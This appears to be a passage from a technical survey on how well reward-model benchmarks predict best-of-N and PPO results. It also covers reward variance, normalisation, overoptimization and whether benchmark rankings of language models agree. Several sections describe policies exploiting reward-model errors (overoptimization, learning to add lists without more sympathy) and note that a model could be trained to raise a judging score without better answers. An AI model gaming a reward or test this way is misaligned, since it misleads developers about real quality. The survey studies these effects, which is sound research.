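Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models in 2025 because they used best-of-N, which doesn't require training the language model. Tülu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations: GSM8K, MATH, IFEval, AlpacaEval 2, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), PopQA (factual questions) and HumanEval+ (programming). Each of the 113 reward models then selected one answer per prompt.

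Average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average downstream results, which is the strongest evidence that a reward-model test can predict downstream performance at all. Scores on the test's maths domain predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. IFEval and PopQA results were harder to predict, but they also correlated less with the other five evaluations.

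The choice of language model probably helped. The team also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B, but too many of their 16 answers were right. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, even a reward model that picks at random will be right 94% of the time. The results for different evaluations stopped correlating with one another, so the team kept the weaker model. This was a sensible way to test reward models, but it means the 0.87 comes from a setting where the choice of reward model matters a lot. A developer with a stronger language model may see much smaller differences on the same tasks.

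### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 of their own reward models, and averaged the scores on nine evaluations. The starting model scored 54.1, and the version trained with DPO on the Tülu 3 preference mix scored 60.3.

Nine of the reward models had normal labels, came from Tülu 3 models and had trained on data that included the Tülu 3 preference mix, the source of the PPO prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies all finished close to the DPO version:

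| Reward model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 55.5 | 49.8 |
| Result of best-of-16 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 51.7 | 53.6 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 48.0 |
| Result of PPO | 59.8 | 60.4 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 60.2 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different sets of evaluations, so the 52.4 and 59.8 for the first reward model are not comparable with each other.)

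The Pearson correlation between the benchmark and PPO can be worked out from these numbers. Write $x$ for a benchmark score and $y$ for a PPO result, and take each one's difference from its mean (60.6 and 60.1):

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{-4.78}{\sqrt{282.4 \times 1.22}} \approx -0.26$$

This does not show that better reward models make worse policies, because with nine data points the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about -0.79 to 0.49. The PPO scores also span only 1.2 points, and much of that could be chance. Reward models 4 and 7 are two runs of the same recipe, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two-thirds as large as the whole range.

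A narrow range makes the correlation nearly useless, but the same data can still limit the estimate of how much a higher benchmark score improves the policy. In a linear fit to the nine points, the policy's score after PPO falls by 0.17 points for every ten points gained on RewardBench 2, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 0.4. PPO itself raised the policy's score by about six points, so in this setup, having any decent reward model mattered far more than having the one with the highest score.

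These results call for some caution because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training settings. Picking the best of several attempts can help a weak reward model catch up, so a developer with time for only one attempt might see larger differences between reward models.

The choice of reward models changes the correlation completely:

| Reward models included | Number | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
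|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except those with flipped labels | 14 | 0.65 | -0.72 |
| The nine above | 9 | 0.71 | -0.26 |
| The nine above, without the lowest scorer | 8 | 0.35 | -0.22 |

The benchmark looks like a fairly good guide to PPO results only when the 17 reward models include the three trained on flipped labels. Those three scored between 6.1 and 41.4 on the benchmark and produced policies that scored between 38.0 and 56.4. Developers can avoid training on flipped labels without a benchmark, but it would be useful for catching a less obvious failure of the same size.

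Best-of-16 is less affected, but its correlation also drops, from 0.87 for 113 reward models to 0.35 among eight similar ones (last row). The 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that a gap of a few points in benchmark score will predict which reward model selects better answers.

### When the reward model and policy have different origins

The correlation of -0.72 among 14 reward models comes mostly from five that did not match the policy or its training prompts. Three of the five started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other two started from a Tülu model but were trained only on the Skywork pairs.

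The reward models below were all trained for one pass over the data at the same learning rate, so the starting model and the data can be compared separately. A cell with two numbers shows results for two reward models with the same published recipe.

| Reward model started from | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 mix and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
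| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 mix | 60.0, 58.9 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 mix and Skywork | 72.6, 72.1 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 mix | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

With both sets of training pairs, starting the reward model from Llama instead of Tülu raised its benchmark score by more than four points and improved the best-of-16 result, but lowered the PPO result by about five points. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17 barely improved the policy, from 54.1 to 54.5. The three Llama-based reward models had the best three results at best-of-16 but the worst three at PPO, excluding the models with flipped labels. Even a full best-of-N experiment would have been misleading for choosing a PPO reward model here.

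Both starting models come from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but they differ in their post-training, so a developer can't assume that two models match just because they have the same name and size. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

Malik and colleagues attribute the weaker PPO results with the Skywork pairs to a mismatch between the reward model's prompts and those used for PPO. The table suggests a simpler explanation, because these reward models also did badly at best-of-16, with 49.2 for the one shown and 50.0 for the other, even though Malik and colleagues describe the mismatched reward models as good at best-of-N. The Skywork pairs helped most with safety and with spotting off-topic answers, and none of the seven best-of-16 evaluations directly measures either. The benchmark score may therefore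 have overstated how useful these reward models would be for PPO and best-of-N.

Changing the training pairs also changes the answers and labels, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of prompts. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tülu mix did no harm, which suggests that the problem came from leaving out the Tülu pairs. Some of the answers in those pairs came from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the model PPO then trained.

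The evidence about starting models is stronger, but it comes from one policy. Malik and colleagues did not test the reverse case, a Tülu-based reward model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy. They also used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the experiment excludes most pairings of models from different families.

### Later tests of the link with training

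*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger link between its test, MRMBench, and PPO results. MRMBench keeps the reward model fixed and trains a small classifier on its internal state at the end of an answer to predict how harmful, helpful, correct, coherent, complex or verbose the answer is. It doesn't compare answers. If the classifier predicts a quality well, the internal state must contain information about it, but this doesn't guarantee that the reward model's score reflects that quality.

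They trained each of two Llama models on five amounts of data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, to produce ten reward models. They then used each reward model to train the same policy with PPO, and compared the policy's answers with those it gave before PPO. The correlation between the reward models' test accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8 for all six qualities.

The contrast with Malik and colleagues probably has more to do with the reward models than with the new kind of test. All ten reward models drew on one data source, so some were better-trained versions of others. A test can then predict PPO results well by detecting which reward model had more data or a larger base model. Results are harder to predict when the data and base model change in ways that help a reward model in one use and hurt it in another.

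Huo and colleagues also give some evidence against a strict rule about lineage. Half of their reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was their own instruction-tuned version of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. This is much the same mismatch as in the Tülu experiment. PPO with one of these reward models still produced a policy that won 57.3% of its comparisons, apparently against the policy before PPO. They did not train a matching reward model for comparison, so the mismatch may have made the improvement smaller, but it did not prevent it.

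The 2026 results are less encouraging for accuracy tests. Shang and colleagues trained Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and the newer GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which scores each answer relative to others to the same prompt). Plain accuracy usually predicted the results less well than their versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by likely harm, and even the weighted versions could predict poorly. The difficulty therefore extends beyond Tülu policies. The link between accuracy and training results is also weak for generative reward models, at 0.37 on HelpSteer3 in *R-Align* (2026), although accuracy there varied by only about three points.

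### Why best-of-N and training give different results

Best-of-N can only select answers that the language model already writes. Suppose it writes a certain answer with probability $\pi(y)$. To return that answer, best-of-N must first draw it at least once in $N$ attempts, so

$$P(\text{best-of-}N \text{ returns } y) \le N\,\pi(y)$$

If the model writes the answer once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 0.16% of the time, however high its reward.

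PPO has no such limit, because the solution to its objective multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. Take the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used. If the rare answer scores 0.5 higher than all the others, which score the same, its relative weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and its new probability is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 22{,}026}{0.0001 \times 22{,}026 + 0.9999} \approx 0.69$$

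Real training stops short of this solution, but each update makes the policy more likely to sample the answer again and reinforce it further. The reward model's scores for rare answers therefore matter much more in PPO than in best-of-16. If the high score was a mistake, best-of-16 would almost never reveal it, while PPO could make that answer the policy's usual one.

Frick and colleagues chose to sample 32 answers for PPE's correctness half partly because, they say, best-of-32 moves a model about as far as PPO does. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model under best-of-N is at most

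$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which gives 1.8 for 16 answers and 2.5 for 32. In the example above, the policy moves by 5.7 on that one prompt. It could do this on a few prompts and barely change on the rest, so its average distance might be no greater than that of best-of-32. Similar average distances don't mean that a reward model faces the same answers in both cases.

This could explain why the Llama-based reward models did so well in best-of-16 and so badly in PPO. In best-of-16, they only compared answers written by Tülu. In PPO, they could gradually shift the policy towards text that Tülu had rarely written. Reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, which might make that shift worse, but Malik and colleagues did not test whether this caused the poor results.

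The nine matched reward models need a different explanation, since their policies were almost equally good. A policy learns from thousands of prompts during training, so unrelated mistakes by the reward model can cancel out, whereas in best-of-N a mistake on a prompt directly gives the user a worse answer.

Suppose that a policy sometimes checks its arithmetic, and that checking always gives the better answer. One reward model scores the checked answer higher on 60% of prompts, and another does so on 80%. When best-of-2 chooses between one checked and one unchecked answer, it returns the worse answer 40% of the time with the first reward model and 20% with the second. Over 1,000 training prompts, the first scores the checked answer higher 600 times and the unchecked answer higher 400 times, a margin of 200, while the second has a margin of 600. Training with either reward model teaches the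 policy to check its arithmetic, and more training can make up for the smaller margin.

The best-of-16 and PPO results for the nine reward models fit this account. Reward model 9 was the worst at selecting answers, 3.2 points behind the next worst, but the policy trained with it scored slightly above the average of the nine. Mistakes cancel only when they are unrelated, though. If a reward model consistently gives higher scores to answers that skip the check, training on more prompts will teach the policy to skip it more reliably. Pairwise accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so two reward models with the same score can produce very different policies.

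## Why an accurate reward model can still train a poor policy

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, how often the policy produces each answer, and whether the scores stay reliable as the policy changes. This may explain why some reward models that scored well on PPE or RewardBench 2 trained weak policies.

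### Reward variance

Suppose a policy answers a prompt in one of three ways, and two reward models score the answers:

| Answer | Probability | True worth | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| **Reward variance** | | | 0.00006 | 0.23 |

Model A ranks all three answers correctly. Model B puts answer 2 above answer 3, so it gets one pair in three wrong. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each answer has its own logit $\theta_y$ (the number that the policy converts into a probability), which changes at the rate

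$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Model A's scores are all within 0.013 of its average, so the policy hardly moves. The policy's average true worth starts at 0.35, and at first it rises about 60 times faster with model B.

Model B's lead is temporary. With model B, the policy gradually settles on answer 2, so its true worth peaks at about 0.56 and then falls towards 0.5. With model A, the policy's true worth rises slowly towards 1. Which reward model is better therefore depends on how long training lasts.

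Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts. If $V$ is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. For policies with a separate logit for each answer, they also prove that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train the policy faster than a perfectly accurate one.

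They tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept its accuracy at 100%. Training the policy with the sixth raised the true reward more slowly than training it with less accurate reward models.

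After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, but only 0.41 with a smaller policy, Pythia 1B. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with the gain, 0.94 for the larger policy and 0.89 for Pythia 1B. Judging by the published rank correlations, each figure appears to be based on six reward models, one of which was built to have low variance.

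High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

### What per-prompt normalisation changes

GRPO usually divides each answer's advantage (its reward minus the average for that prompt) by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. In the example, this turns model A's advantages into -0.90, 0.38 and 1.66, and model B's into -1.00, 1.08 and 0.87. The 60-fold difference disappears, and the true worth initially rises only about 2% faster with model A than with model B. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two sampled answers per prompt, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards,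 so only their ranking matters.

Razin and colleagues instead normalised each reward model's scores with a single mean and standard deviation, calculated from 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The sixth model's shrunken scores therefore stayed tiny compared with its other scores, and it gave the policy almost no training signal on half the prompts. Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation would have largely undone the shrinkage. They did use GRPO in one repeat of a different experiment, the one with public reward models.

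Their scheme may also explain why some learned reward models raised the true reward faster in early training than ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM defined the true reward. Differences between prompts count towards the overall standard deviation but don't help the policy choose between answers to one prompt. Only about a quarter of ArmoRM's variance was between answers to the same prompt, compared with 31% to 63% for the five learned models.

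Normalisation enlarges errors along with real differences. Suppose every score in the example had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Errors would then make up only 0.04% of the variance in model B's scores but 62% in model A's, so normalised updates from model A would be mostly noise.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for reward models in general. In its experiments, dropping the division helped when rewards were finely graded and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster learning and higher peak rewards without the division. It notes that normalisation makes rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 look much the same as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, though the first set reflects a much larger difference in quality.

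Under per-prompt normalisation, low variance is a defect only when the real differences are small compared with the errors. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change that ratio, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it didn't change their results.

### Errors that harm, errors that don't

Variance measures how strongly a reward model pushes the policy, but an error's effect also depends on which answer has the wrong score. Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on training:

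| Error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets the highest score | Harmful, because the policy learns to write it |
| A bad answer that the policy often writes gets a middling score, above the policy's average | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer's score is wrong but below the policy's average | Usually none, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Negligible for a limited training time |
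| A mediocre answer that the policy often writes gets a low score | Can help the policy reach a better answer |

The last case follows from the logit equation. In one of their simulations, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else -1. If the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, its average reward is -0.44. The upward push on the mediocre answer is then 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as large as the push on the best answer, 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. As the policy writes the mediocre answer more often, its average reward approaches 0.8 and the best answer's advantage shrinks.

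If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at -1, the average falls to -0.98 and only the best answer scores above it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer starts out rare enough. The proof assumes the answers are unrelated. If the mediocre and best answers are similar, learning one also makes the other more likely, and the policy may not get stuck on the mediocre answer.

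An accuracy test can miss the second error in the table. For example, a reward model could give the best answer 1, a common bad answer 0.8 and all the other bad answers -1. If the bad answers are equally bad, only pairs that include the best answer have a correct order, and the model ranks all of those correctly.

Long training can still make a policy favor a rare answer that the reward model overrates. Shang and colleagues' guarantee about rare answers applies to a fixed training time, and the answer's initial probability must be exponentially smaller for longer training. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the earlier PPO calculation, in which an answer's probability rose from 1 in 10,000 to 69%, because that calculation gave the end point of training.

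Their alternative to ordinary accuracy is harm-aware accuracy. A reward model passes a test item if the chosen answer beats every rejected one, or if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward on that prompt. Suppose the average is 0.5, the chosen answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The reward model fails this item under ordinary accuracy but passes under harm-aware accuracy, because training would discourage both answers. If the rejected answer scored 0.6, the reward model would fail under both measures.

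One weakness of this rule is that a strong policy's own answers may score higher than every answer in an old test set, in which case every reward model would pass almost every item.

Harm-aware accuracy had only a limited advantage over ordinary accuracy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. In the main experiment, every measure's rank correlation with the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must be about 0.55 to be clearly different from zero. The results give more support to the idea that errors differ in their effects than to harm-aware accuracy as a way of counting them.

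A task with exact rewards provides better evidence for the trap. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions in each answer. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the policy could learn only that one if it earned half a point for each, but could learn both if it was rewarded only for fully correct answers. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including a case where partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

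### Overoptimization

A reward model can improve the policy at first and damage it later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

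Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early benefit and $\beta$ is how quickly errors erode it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

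For best-of-N with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. By $d = 3$, or about 22,000 answers, the gain falls to 0.75, even though each chosen answer scores at least as high on the proxy as before.

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less well supported near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning had to diverge much further from the starting policy than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so the same value of $d$ does not mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

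Their theory also narrows down the cause of the decline. If true reward and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing answers with higher proxy reward still raises the expected true reward. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward adds an average of half a point of true reward. Under these assumptions, regressional Goodhart, which Wen and colleagues use to explain weak policies, can make gains smaller than the proxy reward suggests but cannot turn them into losses. A decline requires another kind of error, such as very high scores for a few terrible answers.

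Only one comparison in these experiments used a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates as the gold score. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well, so those results do not favour either formula.

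Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence. Moving further from the starting policy stops paying off once $K$ passes $\log M$, so the sensible distance depends on the amount of data. More data helps slowly: in the formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 11%.

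Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak best-of-N reward, and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The results are much stronger evidence against growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root than they are for the exact curve. The team added comparisons by adding prompts, 300 comparisons at a time, so some of the benefit may come from prompt variety. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and left trained policies and human preferences to future work.

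### The right verdict for the wrong reason

In an example from *R-Align*, a user says a presentation went terribly. The better reply is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, and the reward model prefers it because of the list. The verdict is correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add lists without becoming more sympathetic.

The team behind *R-Align* checked the written reasons of generative reward models. Gemini 3 Pro first produced a reference explanation for each pair, by combining the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3 or by explaining the known label in RewardBench 2 and PPE. It then checked each reward model's explanation in three steps:

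1. Pick out the decisive differences in the reference explanation, such as a factual error.
2. Check whether the reward model's explanation identifies them.
3. Accept or reject the explanation.

Label accuracy counts all correct verdicts, while the stricter F-Score counts only those with an accepted explanation. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had similar label accuracy, at 74.7% and 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a rejected explanation, against 40% for Qwen3-14B, so their F-Scores were 30.6 and 44.5. Each model also served as the reward model for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy's test results kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

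The F-Score had a correlation of 0.947 on HelpSteer3 with the average test results of the trained policies, and label accuracy had one of 0.366. The published scores imply that these correlations cover seven reward models, namely RRM-32B and six others based on Qwen3. The policy results for those six are available in full, which makes it possible to recalculate the correlations without RRM-32B:

| Test | Label accuracy, all seven | F-Score, all seven | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
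|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The F-Score is still the better predictor on all three tests, but most of its lead comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Leaving that model out is a harsh test of the F-Score, because RRM-32B is exactly the kind of failure it should catch. But RRM-32B is only one case, and with seven reward models the 95% interval around 0.947 runs from about 0.68 to 0.99.

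The team also trained reward models by rewarding only correct verdicts. For Qwen3-14B, this raised label accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with a rejected explanation also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The resulting policy averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 using the untrained reward model, so a lower F-Score did not mean a worse policy here. Rewarding the explanation as well as the verdict raised the policy's average to 61.7.

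Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the answers against them, so a reward model may lose credit for giving a valid reason that Gemini did not choose. A written explanation also may not reflect what caused the verdict. The method doesn't apply to ordinary reward models.

### What a test would have to measure

Testing a reward model for a particular training run would require several answers to each training prompt from the policy itself, and a trusted quality rating for each answer. The covariance between the scores and the ratings, calculated within each prompt, reflects both how far apart the scores are and whether better answers tend to get higher scores. In the three-answer example, it is 0.003 for model A and 0.16 for model B. If the algorithm normalises rewards for each prompt, the correlation is more relevant. It is 1.00 for A and 0.86 for B.

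An average could hide a common bad answer that scores above average, so the test would need to report such answers separately, along with how often the policy writes them. It would also need to repeat the ratings on answers from later in training, because model B looks good at first and becomes harmful only after the policy has changed. To check the reasons behind a score, the test could compare the explanations a generative reward model gives. For an ordinary reward model, it could change an answer's style but keep its content, as RM-Bench does, and check whether the score changes.

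None of the experiments above measured all of this for the same reward models. Such measurements would apply to one policy, one set of prompts and one algorithm, and they would need answers from later in training, which don't exist until someone has trained the policy. For a developer with only a few candidate reward models, a short training run with each may be less work.

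## Whether language-model rankings agree across evaluation datasets

A developer who does a short training run with each candidate reward model still has to decide which tuned model is best, and the answer can depend on the test. Rankings from different tests mostly agree when the language models differ widely in ability. They agree much less for close competitors or variants of one model, which are what a developer usually has to compare.

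### Agreement at release and afterwards

Developers often promote automatic tests by how well they reproduce Chatbot Arena's ranking. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported a correlation of 98.6% for Arena-Hard. Dubois and colleagues reported that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. White and colleagues reported lower correlations for LiveBench, 0.91 with Chatbot Arena and 0.88 with Arena-Hard.

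In November 2025, Liu and colleagues at Yale compared several tests on 23 models. They used Arena's style-controlled ranking from April of that year as the standard, and also averaged each model's rank on each test with its rank on IFEval:

| Test | Spearman correlation with Arena | After averaging ranks with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose grading | 0.919 | – |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
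| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.936 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.816 | 0.900 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.761 | 0.891 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |

All the automatic alignment tests did worse than at release, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the stronger models in their comparison. The results also depend on which ranking is used as the standard. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.936 with Arena's ranking without style control.

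Correcting for style or length didn't bring either test's ranking closer to Arena's, even though Arena's was style-controlled. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that a correction that makes a test harder to game also makes its ranking more accurate.

The 23 models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Tülu 2 70B, which is 109 places lower on Arena, and this wide range raises every test's correlation with Arena. Among the 12 models that rank highest on Arena, the correlation calculated from published scores is only 0.62 for Arena-Hard, 0.49 for IFEval and 0.34 for length-controlled AlpacaEval.

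### Why adding IFEval helps

IFEval's loose version had the highest correlation with human votes of any single test in the table, which seems surprising for a test checked by a program. Much of the improvement in the last column therefore comes from IFEval. Averaging it with AlpacaEval's uncorrected ranking gave a worse result than IFEval alone.

Arena-Hard does add something, because it and IFEval misplace different models. These are five models' places among the 23, with ties sharing a place:

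| Model | Arena | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 10 | 13 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 11 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14 | 9 | 6.5 | 15 |

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use an LLM judge, and both rank the two Llama models lower and Mistral Small higher than Arena does. Across all 23 models, their differences from Arena's ranking have a correlation of 0.74. IFEval's differences from Arena's ranking have a correlation of only 0.14 with Arena-Hard's and -0.02 with AlpacaEval's.

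If two tests have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $c$, averaging them leaves an error variance of

$$\frac{1+c}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging two tests removes 43% of the error variance when their errors have a correlation of 0.14, but only 13% when the correlation is 0.74, so a second LLM-judged test is a poor check on the first.

Averaging Arena-Hard with IFEval doesn't help among Arena's top 12, where it gives 0.62, the same as Arena-Hard alone. Both tests rank Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B too high, so averaging can't correct those errors.

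### Ranking models by how well they judge

Liu and colleagues also tried ranking language models by their ability to judge other models' answers. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers to Arena-Hard prompts and kept the pairs on which its verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Each language model then judged 2,671 of these pairs and was scored on its agreement with GPT-4o.

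In an initial test with 15 models, those that were better at judging answers also tended to write answers that GPT-4o preferred. The rankings by judging and writing ability had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.84 on AlpacaEval. The ranking by judging ability had a correlation of 0.856 with Arena's human votes, or 0.885 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the labels. Averaging either version with IFEval raised the correlation with Arena to 0.946, the same as averaging Arena-Hard with IFEval.

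Using human labels did not give a higher correlation with Arena, which was 0.813 when the models judged HelpSteer3 pairs for which annotators had a strong preference. Liu and colleagues suspect that HelpSteer3's prompts were less carefully chosen than Arena-Hard's. They also warn that a developer could raise a model's score by training it to judge, without improving its answers.

### Variants of one model

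High agreement across many models can disappear when the models are variants of one another. Suppose that a score on any test is the sum of a general quality with variance $G$ and a part specific to that test with variance $S$. If the specific parts are independent, the correlation between two tests is

$$\frac{G}{G+S}$$

Suppose the part of a score specific to each test has a standard deviation of 3 points. Across models whose general quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between two tests is 100/109, or 0.92. Across variants of one model whose general quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation between the same two tests is 4/13, or 0.31.

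In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained the same instruction-tuned models with DPO, changing only the learning rate (the size of each update) and $\beta$. For Qwen3 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 rating points apart, while DPO's improvement over the instruction-tuned model was 176 points. The worst settings left the model rated lower than before DPO.

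They ranked the variants of each model on four chat tests (Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Arena-style rating) and seven fixed tests of subjects such as science, mathematics and instruction following. This table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of tests of the same kind:

| Model | Pairs of chat tests | Pairs of fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 |
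| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 | -0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The low figure for chat tests on Llama 3.1 8B comes entirely from AlpacaEval. The other three tests ranked the nine variants almost identically, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. AlpacaEval's correlations with them were -0.17, -0.28 and -0.42. With only nine variants, a rank correlation must be about 0.7 above or below zero to be clearly different from it, so AlpacaEval's ranking may have been unrelated to the others rather than opposed to them.

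Every pair of chat tests agreed at least somewhat on Qwen3 8B, so model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval might be more sensitive to the prompt because it gives one-token verdicts without reasoning. AlpacaEval also compares each answer with one from GPT-4, while Arena-Hard and MT-Bench in this experiment used answers from the same model before DPO. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

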